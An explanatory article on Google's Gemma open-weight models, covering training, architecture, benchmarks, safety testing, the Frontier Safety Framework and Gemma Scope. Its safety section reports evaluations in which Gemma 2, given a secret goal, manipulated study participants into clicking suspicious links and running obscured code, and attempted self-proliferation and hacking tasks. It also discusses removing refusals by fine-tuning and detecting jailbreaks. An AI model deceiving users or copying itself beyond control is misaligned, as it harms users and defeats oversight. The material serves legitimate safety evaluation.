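# Google's Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n open-weight models

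## What are Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n, and how were they built?

Gemma is a family of small language models from Google DeepMind, built with the same research and technology as Gemini, Google's commercial line. The largest Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models have about 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the smallest models run on a phone. Gemma is open-weight, meaning that Google publishes these parameters, also called weights. Anyone can technically download a model, run it on their own hardware and alter it, regardless of what the licence says about use. Gemini's users don't have access to its weights and send requests to Google's servers instead.

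Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token. A pre-trained model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests and to refuse some of them. Google releases both versions, and anyone who downloads either can train it further on their own data (fine-tuning).

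Google released the 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models (B for billions of parameters) on 27 June 2024, the date on the first version of the technical report, *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024). *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) announced the 2B model on 31 July, along with the Gemma Scope interpretability tools and the ShieldGemma content classifiers. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) launched Gemma 3 in four sizes on 12 March 2025. Google previewed Gemma 3n, a separate design for phones and laptops, on 20 May 2025 and fully released it on 26 June. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) described the full release for developers. Gemma 4 replaced all these models on 2 April 2026, as *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) announced.

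| | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 3n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | June and July 2024 | March 2025 | June 2025 (preview in May) |
| Sizes | 2B, 9B, 27B | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | E2B, E4B |
| Pre-training tokens | 2, 8 and 13 trillion | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | about 11 trillion |
| Longest context | 8,192 tokens | 128K (32K for the 1B) | 32K |
| Input | text | text; images from 4B up | text, images, video, audio |

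The size labels are approximate. The "2B" Gemma 2 has 2.6 billion parameters, and 590 million of them, more than a fifth, are in the embedding table, which maps each of about 256,000 possible tokens to a vector. The table is that large because Gemma inherits its vocabulary from Gemini, which has to cover many languages. In a 27B model, the table is only a small share of the parameters.

### Distillation

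The usual way to improve a small model was to train it on more text, and by 2024 this was paying poorly. The Gemma Team points out in the *Gemma 2* report that the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens for gains of less than one or two per cent. The team tried to extract more from each token instead. In distillation, a small "student" model trains to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. Write $c$ for the text so far, $P_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $P_S$ for the student's. Training then looks for the student that minimises

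$$-\sum_{t} P_T(t \mid c)\,\log P_S(t \mid c).$$

The sum is over every possible next token $t$. Ordinary pre-training is the special case in which $P_T$ assigns probability 1 to the actual next token.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", the next word is "sofa", and the teacher model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1. One student model gives the three words 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another copies the teacher exactly. The ordinary training loss depends only on the probability of "sofa", so it is lower for the first student, at 0.22 against 0.51 (in natural logarithms). The distillation loss is lower for the copy, at 0.90 against 1.05, because the first student underrates "floor". With distillation, each position in the text therefore gives the student information about every plausible next word, including those the text doesn't use.

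To measure the effect of distillation, the team trained a 2B model twice on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once with a 7B teacher. The model trained from scratch averaged 60.3 over three benchmarks, and the distilled model averaged 67.7. The team also tested students of 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters. Distillation lowered their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, by two points at every size (from 17 to 15 for the largest).

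This is good evidence that distillation helps at an equal number of tokens, but weaker evidence that it saves compute overall, since training the teacher and running it over the student's training data also take compute. The team also cites the released 2B model, which beat its Gemma 1 predecessor by 50.0 to 44.0 on an average of eight benchmarks after training on fewer tokens. The architecture had also changed, so distillation may not explain all of that gain.

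Google used distillation for only the 2B and 9B models of Gemma 2 and trained the 27B from scratch. For Gemma 3, it distilled every size. To keep the work manageable, the team used only 256 of the vocabulary's 262,000 tokens at each position. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the team sampled these tokens according to the teacher's probabilities, set the probability of all others to zero, and rescaled the remaining probabilities. The team also found that a small student did better with a larger teacher in long training runs, and that the common belief in favor of smaller teachers held only for short ones.

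The team also used distillation in instruction tuning. For Gemma 2, they trained the model on example prompts with responses mostly written by a larger model. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers scores the model's output. The reward model was about ten times the size of the model being trained. Finally, the team averaged the weights of several finished models. For Gemma 3, they again used a larger teacher and added rewards based on running the model's code and checking its mathematics against known answers.

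### Local and global attention

A language model generates text one token at a time, and at each step its attention layers use the earlier tokens. To avoid repeating computation for those tokens, the software stores a key vector and a value vector for each one, in each layer, in the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text, and in a long conversation it can take up about as much memory as the model's weights.

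Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 contain the growth by mixing two kinds of layer. A global layer draws on the whole context. A local layer draws only on a sliding window of recent tokens, so the software can discard its older keys and values. Gemma 2 alternates the two, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five local layers for each global one and a window of 1,024. Take six layers and a text of 32,768 tokens, and count one entry for each token that a layer has to keep:

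| Pattern | Calculation | Token entries |
|---|---|---|
| All global | 6 × 32,768 | 196,608 |
| Gemma 2 (1:1, window 4,096) | 3 × 32,768 + 3 × 4,096 | 110,592 |
| Gemma 3 (5:1, window 1,024) | 1 × 32,768 + 5 × 1,024 | 37,888 |

Gemma 3's pattern needs less than a fifth of the cache that an all-global pattern would. The middle row is hypothetical, because Gemma 2 was limited to 8,192 tokens. At that length, its pattern stores 36,864 entries, only a quarter fewer than the 49,152 of an all-global pattern. The choice of pattern matters more as the text gets longer, so the team revised it when it set out to extend the context.

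Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also shrink the cache by having groups of parallel attention "heads" share one set of keys and values, and this saving multiplies with the previous one. In Gemma 2, two heads share each set, which halves the cache. A 9B test model with sharing averaged 50.8 over four benchmarks, compared with 50.3 for one without it.

Most of Gemma 3's layers are local, meaning they look only at nearby text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* shows that perplexity barely changed even with seven local layers for every global one. But perplexity is a poor test of whether a model can use information from a hundred pages earlier, because most words are predictable from the few sentences before them. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists Gemma 3 27B at 13.5 on a test of retrieving one of eight similar items from 128K tokens of text, and Gemma 4 31B at 66.4. Both models have five local layers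 for every global one, so that ratio alone cannot explain Gemma 3's low score.

Google pre-trained Gemma 3 on sequences of 32K tokens. It extended the context of the 4B, 12B and 27B models to 128K only at the end, by rescaling the signal that encodes each token's position. The 1B model stayed at 32K. The larger models' perplexity worsened quickly beyond 128K.

### Images and smaller files

Gemma 3 was the first numbered Gemma generation to accept images, though its 1B model cannot process them. A separate encoder, a version of Google's SigLIP with about 400 million parameters, condenses each 896-by-896-pixel image into 256 vectors, which the language model processes much as it processes tokens. The team kept the encoder frozen while training the language model and used the same encoder for the three larger sizes.

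Squeezing an image into a fixed square can make some pictures, such as a long receipt, unreadable. Pan & Scan addresses this by cutting such an image into crops and encoding each one separately, which slows processing. It raised the pre-trained 27B model's score on InfographicVQA, a test of questions about infographics, from 59.4 to 76.4.

Google also released quantized versions, which store each parameter with fewer bits. The 27B model's weights take up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 14.1 GB at 4 bits. Rounding this coarse normally makes a model worse, so Google trained each model for about 5,000 more steps with the rounding simulated, using distillation with the unrounded model's probabilities as the target. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) reports that this removed 54% of the worsening in perplexity that one common 4-bit format otherwise causes.

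They conclude that the 27B model fits comfortably on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The weights do fit, but the cache needs room as well. The Gemma 3 report lists 32.8 GB for the same 4-bit model with a cache for 32,768 tokens, which is too much for the card. That figure is puzzling because it implies a cache of 18.7 GB, about a third of the size of the unquantized weights, whereas in the team's own experiment on a 2B model the overhead was below 15% with three local layers per global one. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists a cache of just 1.10 GB for a 31B model at the same length. The Gemma 3 table may assume a full-length cache in every layer, in which case a 3090 has more room for the cache than the table suggests.

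### Gemma 3n

Gemma 3n saves memory in a different way, by reducing how much its parameters take up. The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective". The two models contain about 5 and 8 billion parameters, but *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) states that they run in 2 GB and 3 GB of working memory.

The larger model contains the smaller one. The technique comes from *MatFormer* (2023), a paper named after the matryoshka, or Russian nesting doll, and the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, which expands a token's vector into a long row of artificial neurons and then shrinks it again. These blocks make up around 60% of a model's size and computation. MatFormer defines a series of sub-models that each use the first $m$ neurons of the row, with $m$ increasing until the largest sub-model uses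 them all. Halving the blocks of an ordinary model would ruin its output, but here the training optimises the small and full versions together, so the first neurons have to work without the rest.

Each feed-forward layer in Gemma 3n has 16,384 neurons at full width and 8,192 at its narrowest. Developers can download E2B, which runs inference up to twice as fast as the full E4B model, or build intermediate sizes by choosing a width for each layer and skipping some layers, a method Sanseviero and Ballantyne call Mix-n-Match. The May preview had advertised trading quality for speed "on the fly", but the June release could not switch a running model between the two sizes.

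Per-layer embeddings, rather than nesting, let a Gemma 3n model with 5 billion parameters use about as much fast memory as one with 2 billion. An ordinary model looks up a token's vector once, at the bottom of the network. Gemma 3n also gives every layer its own small table, with an entry for each token in the vocabulary. Together the tables are large, but using them takes little computation because a layer needs only one row for any given token. They can therefore stay outside the accelerator (the graphics chip or similar processor that does most of the arithmetic, and whose fast memory is scarce) while the main processor fetches the rows. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* says E2B loads over 5 billion parameters in standard use, but 1.91 billion when the tables are held elsewhere and the audio and vision parts are not loaded.

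So the lowest figure describes a text-only model. The 2 GB claim must also depend on quantization, since 1.91 billion parameters at 16 bits each would need 3.8 GB. The small Gemma 4 models also use per-layer embeddings.

Gemma 3n also accepts audio alongside text. An encoder based on Google's Universal Speech Model converts every 160 milliseconds of sound into one token. The launch software handled clips of up to 30 seconds, or about 188 tokens. The audio feature is intended for transcribing speech and translating it into text in another language. Sanseviero and Ballantyne found translation strongest between English and Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. To process long inputs faster, the model's upper layers reuse keys and values from a middle layer, which Sanseviero and Ballantyne say doubles prompt processing speed compared with Gemma 3 4B.

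### Results at the time

Google's headline result for each release was its score on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the answer they prefer. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings. In March 2025, Gemma 2 27B was rated 1220 and Gemma 3 27B was rated 1338, the latter based on preliminary votes. By the standard Elo formula, a 118-point gap means voters would choose the newer model about two-thirds of the time.

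An Arena score measures human preference, and people may prefer a clear, agreeable answer to a correct one. Gemma 3n E4B did well on Arena but poorly on a test of scientific knowledge. Sanseviero and Ballantyne reported that it scored above 1300 on Arena, the first model under 10 billion parameters to do so, and within 40 points of Gemma 3 27B. Its model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists a score of 23.7% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on the test's four-option, graduate-level science questions.

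Gemma 3 improved on Gemma 2 much more in math than in science. The 27B model's score rose from 55.6 to 89.0 on MATH, a collection of competition problems, but only from 34.3 to 42.4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The 4B Gemma 3 scored 75.6 on MATH, far above the 27B Gemma 2, but scored lower than that model on GPQA Diamond, at 30.8. This is roughly what one would expect, because Gemma 3's training newly rewarded correct answers to math problems. Such training can make a small model work through problems more reliably, but it adds little scientific knowledge. Leaked test questions could also inflate MATH scores, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the 27B model also rose from 14.8 to 60.3 on HiddenMath, a set of problems that Google keeps private.

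In June 2026, fifteen months after its release, Gemma 3 27B ranked 157th on the Arena leaderboard with 1366 points, while Gemma 4 31B had 1451 (ratings drift as the pool of models and voters changes). On GPQA Diamond, Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3. The smallest Gemma 4, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, scored 43.4, a point above Gemma 3 27B, which is more than ten times its size.

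## What did Google test before releasing the weights, and what did it find?

Google can patch or withdraw a Gemini model, but not copies of Gemma that people have already downloaded, so it has to find any serious problem before release. Google calls its most formal pre-release tests assurance evaluations. According to the Gemma 3n model card on Hugging Face, staff outside the development team run them to inform the release decision. These staff withhold the prompts from the developers, so that nobody can tune the model to pass, and report notable results to Google's Responsibility & Safety Council.

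Google published far more of these results for Gemma 2 than for any later Gemma model. The *Gemma 2* report covers hacking, self-proliferation, persuasion and dangerous knowledge. Many of the tasks came from a suite that Google DeepMind also used on Gemini, so the two families can be compared.

### Hacking and self-proliferation

The hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. The Gemma Team used a public set called InterCode-CTF, a harder set from Google, and a challenge based on Hack the Box, a training site for security specialists. The team left out the InterCode challenges that need internet access for security reasons, so its scores are not comparable with other laboratories' scores.

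Self-proliferation means that a model copies itself to other machines and acquires the resources, such as computing power, to keep running there. One task was to set up an open-source language model on a cloud server. The team recorded whether the model completed each task from start to finish, and separately tested it on the intermediate steps, or milestones.

| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
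|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 | 34 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking set | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Hack the Box | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation, whole challenges | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation, milestones | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 22 of 45 |

Gemma 2 27B solved many more of the InterCode hacking challenges than CodeGemma 7B, an earlier open-weight model for programming, which solved 12. Gemma 2 27B solved almost none of the harder sets of challenges. It also failed the easiest self-proliferation challenge, which was to install a Bitcoin wallet. In one challenge, it completed every milestone separately but could not carry out the whole sequence.

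These results are good evidence that Gemma 2 could not have spread or attacked systems by itself. They are weaker evidence that it could not help a person who steps in whenever it gets stuck, since it completed about half the milestones. The team tried to measure this risk by estimating how much information an expert would have to supply for the model to finish all ten challenges. Gemma 2 needed 12,462 bits, compared with 11,046 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13,026 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

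Google used five multiple-choice datasets to test whether the model could recognize security flaws in code. The model scored between 50% and 63% on four of them, which is close to guessing, and 72% on the fifth, about the same as Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

### Persuasion

For the persuasion studies, Google recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. In the first, "Charm offensive", each of 100 participants played friends with the model, catching up after a long time. Afterwards, 80% said they felt a personal connection with Gemma 2 27B, and 75% said they would speak to it again, the highest share for any of the four models tested.

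In the "Hidden agenda" test of deception, researchers told participants that the chatbot would help them learn new things, but gave it a secret goal. It persuaded 34% of them to click a suspicious link, 9% to look up a researcher's email address and 11% to run obscured code in their browser. The Gemini models succeeded about as often. The team suspects that people were trusting because they were in a paid study, so the same tricks might work less often elsewhere.

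In "Money talks", the model tried to persuade people to donate part of a £20 bonus to charity. Average donations ranged from £2.61 to £4.10 across four models and a group that used no chatbot. The team found no significant difference between Gemma 2 and the others, including the no-chatbot group.

"Web of Lies" used short conversations about simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. In half of them, the persuader argued for the wrong answer. Human persuaders produced a 23% shift toward it, with a margin of error of 14 points. Gemma 2 produced a 1% shift away from it, with a margin of 4 points, so it had no measurable effect. The column headings describe these figures as average shifts in belief, but the caption describes them as shares of participants who changed their minds. When arguing for the truth, Gemma 2 did about as well as people, with 18% compared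 with their 20%.

Gemma 2 was good at charming people but bad at lying to them. This may be partly because instruction tuning discourages false statements. If so, the test partly measured the effect of that training rather than the model's ability to lie, and someone with the weights could fine-tune the model to reverse it. The reports on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 describe safety tests of the instruction-tuned models but don't mention any tests of versions fine-tuned to cause harm.

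### Dangerous knowledge, toxic text and memorized data

The team used multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards. It concluded that Gemma 2's knowledge was "low" but published no score, so readers cannot tell how far the model was from a worrying result or what Google would have counted as one. Multiple-choice questions also don't show whether a model can guide someone through practical work. For the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023) reports that people instead judged the models' responses to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

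Google also checked how often Gemma 2 broke the company's content policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous instructions and similar harms. Staff generated a large number of hostile requests, and human raters labeled the answers. The team calls the violation rate significantly lower overall but again doesn't give the rate. In a separate comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o on prompts about safety, raters preferred Gemma 2 27B's answer in 49.6% of cases and GPT-4o's in 39.6%. The older Gemma 1.1 7B had won 37.4% and lost 51.8%.

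Results on automated benchmarks were less favorable. On Toxigen, where a higher score means more toxic output, the 2B model went from 29.6 in the Gemma 1.1 generation to 48.3. The 9B model scored 39.3, barely worse than the older 7B's 38.8. Scores on RealToxicity, a similar benchmark, also rose slightly at both sizes. The team published these figures without discussing them. They suggest that the smallest model got worse in at least one respect. This is consistent with the human ratings, since a model can refuse more hostile requests and still produce more toxic text in other settings. Scores on most of the bias benchmarks improved. On Winogender, for example, the 9B model scored 79.2, compared with 57.6 for the older 7B.

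The last group of tests concerned privacy, because a language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, including personal details. The team took passages from across the training set, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Gemma 2 gave an exact match less than 0.1% of the time, and did so more often for code, Wikipedia and scientific text than for other sources. An automated scan found no highly sensitive personal data in the memorized output, and less sensitive personal data in 0.00026% of it. The scan ignores context and often flags text wrongly, so the true figure is probably lower. These are averages over a huge and varied dataset, so the model could still reproduce a few passages almost every time.

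### What Google published for Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n

Nine months later, Google published much less. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes a "streamlined" set of safety tests: the policy-violation test and the CBRN questions. The team kept the CBRN questions because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than Gemma 2. They again concluded that the model's CBRN knowledge was "low" and again gave no score. They reported no tests of hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion.

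Google repeated the memorization test for Gemma 3 and found lower rates than for any earlier Gemma or Gemini model in the comparison. Near-copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so counting only exact copies would have missed most of the memorization. A scan of the memorized output found no personal information. Google also mentions evaluating the new image input, but the report's safety section gives no separate result for it.

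Google published only a model card for Gemma 3n. The safety tests it describes covered child safety, content such as harassment and violence, and "representational harms" such as stereotyping. Google found "minimal policy violations" without external filters, and fewer severe ones than in earlier Gemma models. It published no violation rates and no results on CBRN knowledge or hacking. Google trained the model on more than 140 languages, but the test prompts were mostly in English, which the card acknowledges as a limitation.

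Google does not appear to have published a technical report on Gemma 3n. The Gemma Team's 2026 report on Gemma 4 cites technical reports for Gemma 1, 2 and 3 but only a web page for Gemma 3n.

| Results published | Gemma 2 (report) | Gemma 3 (report) | Gemma 3n (model card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, self-proliferation, persuasion | scores | none | none |
| CBRN knowledge | "low", no score | "low", no score | none |
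| Policy violations | summary, plus comparison with GPT-4o | summary | summary |
| Toxicity and bias | scores | none | summary |
| Memorization | rates | rates | none |

Google may have run tests that it did not publish, but the Gemma 3 team says it did less testing and explains why.

### Relying on tests of a stronger model

Google used the heuristic that "thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often provides sufficient assurance for less ..." so it would reserve in-depth tests of dangerous capabilities for models that might pose a heightened risk.

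Tests of a stronger model can set an upper bound on what a weaker one can do. If Google found that the stronger model could not carry out a certain kind of attack, a model that is worse at every skill the attack requires shouldn't be able to either. The argument fails if the stronger model turned out to be dangerous, or if the "weaker" model is better at one of the relevant skills.

The Gemma 2 results show how well this would have worked, because Google had given Gemini the same tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro equaled or beat Gemma 2 27B on every hacking and self-proliferation measure. Someone who had seen only Gemini 1.5 Pro's results would have correctly concluded that Gemma 2 could not complete the challenges that Gemini failed. Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have been a worse guide, because it did better than Gemma 2 on Google's own hacking set but worse on InterCode-CTF and the self-proliferation milestones.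 The heuristic therefore needs a reference model that is clearly more capable than the model being assessed.

In March 2025, Gemma 3 27B outscored Gemini 1.5 Pro on two mathematics benchmarks, although it trailed on science, coding and factual knowledge. Gemini 2.0 Pro was a better reference because it beat Gemma 3 27B on all ten benchmarks the team compared. But Google had not published dangerous-capability test results for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) cites the policy advocate Thomas Woodside, who pointed out in April 2025 that Google's last report on such tests dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced in February 2024.

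One partial exception was *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which reported hacking results for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in the month of Gemma 3's release. The researchers used 50 challenges that an outside company had written and kept private, so the answers could not have leaked into the training data. The model solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale and did not give them breakthrough abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash outscored Gemma 3 27B on all ten benchmarks, so these results support skipping the hacking tests, but they have no bearing on persuasion or self-proliferation.

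Better evidence came too late to inform the decision to release Gemma 3. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) criticized the company for launching it without a safety report. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gave a full account in July. Google had run its whole suite of tests on the new model, which was markedly better than Gemini 2.0 Pro, and concluded that the model reached none of the company's thresholds for severe risk. If that is right, Gemma 3 was almost certainly below those thresholds too.

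In hindsight, this supports Google's decision, but a model below the thresholds can still be harmful. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's CBRN answers were accurate and detailed enough to potentially lower some barriers for people with few resources. Google also published this evidence four months after it released the Gemma 3 weights. It had probably seen more evidence by March than it had published, since the July report compares the new model's CBRN scores with those of earlier models, but nobody outside the company could check.

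The heuristic is much weaker for safeguards. Google can filter requests to Gemini on its own servers, look for signs of misuse and respond. Gemma's users can run the model without these protections. They can also fine-tune it to stop refusing, and an altered Gemma might do things that an unaltered Gemini would not. For the upper bound to cover that case, Google would have to test the stronger model with its refusals removed as well.

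### The Frontier Safety Framework

The thresholds come from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy first published on 17 May 2024, six weeks before Gemma 2. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model would reach one of these levels if it could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware, which is far beyond the ability of a model that cannot install a Bitcoin wallet.

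Under a footnote in this first version, a model's capabilities include any that result from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning. A company that publishes a model's weights can easily foresee that some people will try to train the refusals away. By this standard, Google should have tested versions of Gemma altered in that way, and it has reported no such tests. However, the first version was a pilot that Google aimed to implement by early 2025, so it is hard to say that Gemma 2 violated it.

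Version 2.0 of the policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), was published on 4 February 2025 and was in force for Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n. It says Google intends to test its "most powerful frontier models" regularly. The Gemma models were not among these, so the shorter set of tests was consistent with the policy. Version 2.0 also replaced the earlier passage on fine-tuning with a vaguer reference to "scaffolding and other augmentations", meaning tools and other additions that help a model perform better.

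Version 2.0 acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove its safeguards, so it recommends a level of protection against theft for the weights of any model that reaches a critical level. Google may relax these recommendations if a model is not meaningfully more capable than others that are widely available and have caused no severe harm, or if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. Version 2.0 gives no method for weighing benefits against risks and sets no additional tests for open-weight models.

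The policy protects the public from a dangerous Gemma model mainly by requiring Google to identify the danger before release. Securing weights against theft is pointless when anyone can download them, and Google cannot filter requests that never reach its servers. Accurate capability tests therefore matter more for Gemma than for Gemini, yet Google tested Gemma 3 less thoroughly. The best defense of that choice is that Gemma 3 was well behind the most capable models. Google also argued that the release would add negligibly to existing risks.

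### Gemma 4

Google published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* in July 2026, three months after releasing the models. The team says the models underwent "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". They improved on earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, and unjustified refusals remained low. As with Gemma 3n, Google tested them without external filters and found few policy violations in responses to text and images.

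The safety section of the Gemma 4 report contains no scores and no results on CBRN knowledge, hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion. It drops the earlier one-word verdict on CBRN knowledge, and the main text no longer includes the memorization test. If "the same" evaluations include the dangerous-capability tests that Google ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google has results for Gemma 4 that it left out of the report.

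Google published a revised *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April, two weeks after releasing Gemma 4. It keeps the exception for open releases whose benefits outweigh their risks. Under it, Google may also check models behind the frontier for significant gains in capability to decide whether they need a full assessment.

Gemma 4 would be an obvious candidate for such a check. On Terminal Bench Hard, a test of difficult command-line tasks, Gemma 3 27B scored 4% and Gemma 4 31B scored 36%. Hacking challenges require many of the same skills, and Google has not published hacking results for any Gemma model since Gemma 2.

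## What is Gemma Scope, and what has it shown about the models' internals?

Gemma Scope is a set of tools for studying which concepts a Gemma model represents internally as it processes text, and how these lead to its output. Google DeepMind published one version for Gemma 2 in 2024 and another for Gemma 3 in 2025. Outside researchers can use the tools because they can run the models themselves and record the activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

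Neurons are usually active for many unrelated things, as Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains, so researchers can't simply look at single neurons to see what a model is representing. A common hypothesis is that models represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so multiple concepts have to share the same neurons. This works because few concepts matter at any one moment. For example, hardly any text involves both relativity and eggs.

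### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, together with how strongly it is active, is a latent. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define an encoder, which computes the strength of every latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

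$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions in the dictionary, and there are many more of them than numbers in $\mathbf{x}$. In Gemma 3 1B, for example, $\mathbf{x}$ has 1,152 numbers, and the smallest SAEs have 16,384 latents.

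The function $\sigma$ decides which latents are active. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent $i$ its own threshold $\theta_i$:

$$\sigma(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU sets inputs below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, inputs of 0.3 and 0.8 become 0 and 0.8. The older ReLU function removes only negative numbers, so it would have kept the 0.3. Earlier SAEs discouraged weak activations with a penalty on the size of all activations, which also shrank the strong ones.

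Training minimizes

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active latents (one, in the example above) multiplied by $\lambda$, the penalty per latent. Google scaled the activations so that their average squared length was 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, activating another latent lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than a thousandth of that average. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, a $\lambda$ of 0.0006 left about 50 latents active per token.

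Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. They work out what a latent represents after training, by looking at the texts that activate it most. One latent in Google's examples activates on "hot cakes", "knock their socks off" and "hit the nail on the head", so it seems to represent idioms.

### The 2024 release

Before Gemma Scope, most work on SAEs covered tiny models or a single layer of a larger one, because training SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lieberum and colleagues trained them at three points in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. They also covered three of the 27B model's 46 layers. The main release contains over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents, although many of these probably overlap. Training took more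 than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used for its 2020 language model GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk.

To test an SAE, the team replaced the model's activations at one point with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured how much the next-token prediction loss rose. It rose most for SAEs on the residual stream, which makes sense because later layers receive everything through that stream, whereas a single block contributes only a small part of it. The SAEs did best on formulaic math problems and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because their training text was mostly English.

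The team trained most of the SAEs on the pre-trained models, but many safety questions concern the instruction-tuned versions. To test whether the SAEs would work on those versions too, they had the instruction-tuned 9B model answer 1,024 prompts and spliced in SAEs from both versions. Those from the pre-trained model raised the loss almost as little as those trained on the instruction-tuned model. The team suggests that instruction tuning mostly changes the weight given to existing concepts and adds a few chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

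This comparison was less demanding than it sounds, because the SAEs for the instruction-tuned model had also trained on ordinary documents, formatted to look like chat, rather than on the model's real answers. Neither set had much chance to learn concepts specific to conversation.

### Harmful requests and linear probes

In March 2025 the same team reported a disappointing result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). They argued that if SAEs were going to be as useful as many researchers hoped, they should already help with some practical task. The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B from its layer 20 activations. Many of the requests included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals.

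The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. A second test set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks absent from training. It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, with weights fitted to the labeled examples. The team scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

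No single latent could match this even on the training data. Probes that combined about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, since a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Training the SAEs further on real chat data closed only about half the gap.

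The SAEs lost information, which was part of the problem. A linear probe fitted to an SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one fitted to the original activations, and 0.002 lower on familiar prompts. A small rise in loss on the splicing test therefore doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction keeps the information needed for a particular task.

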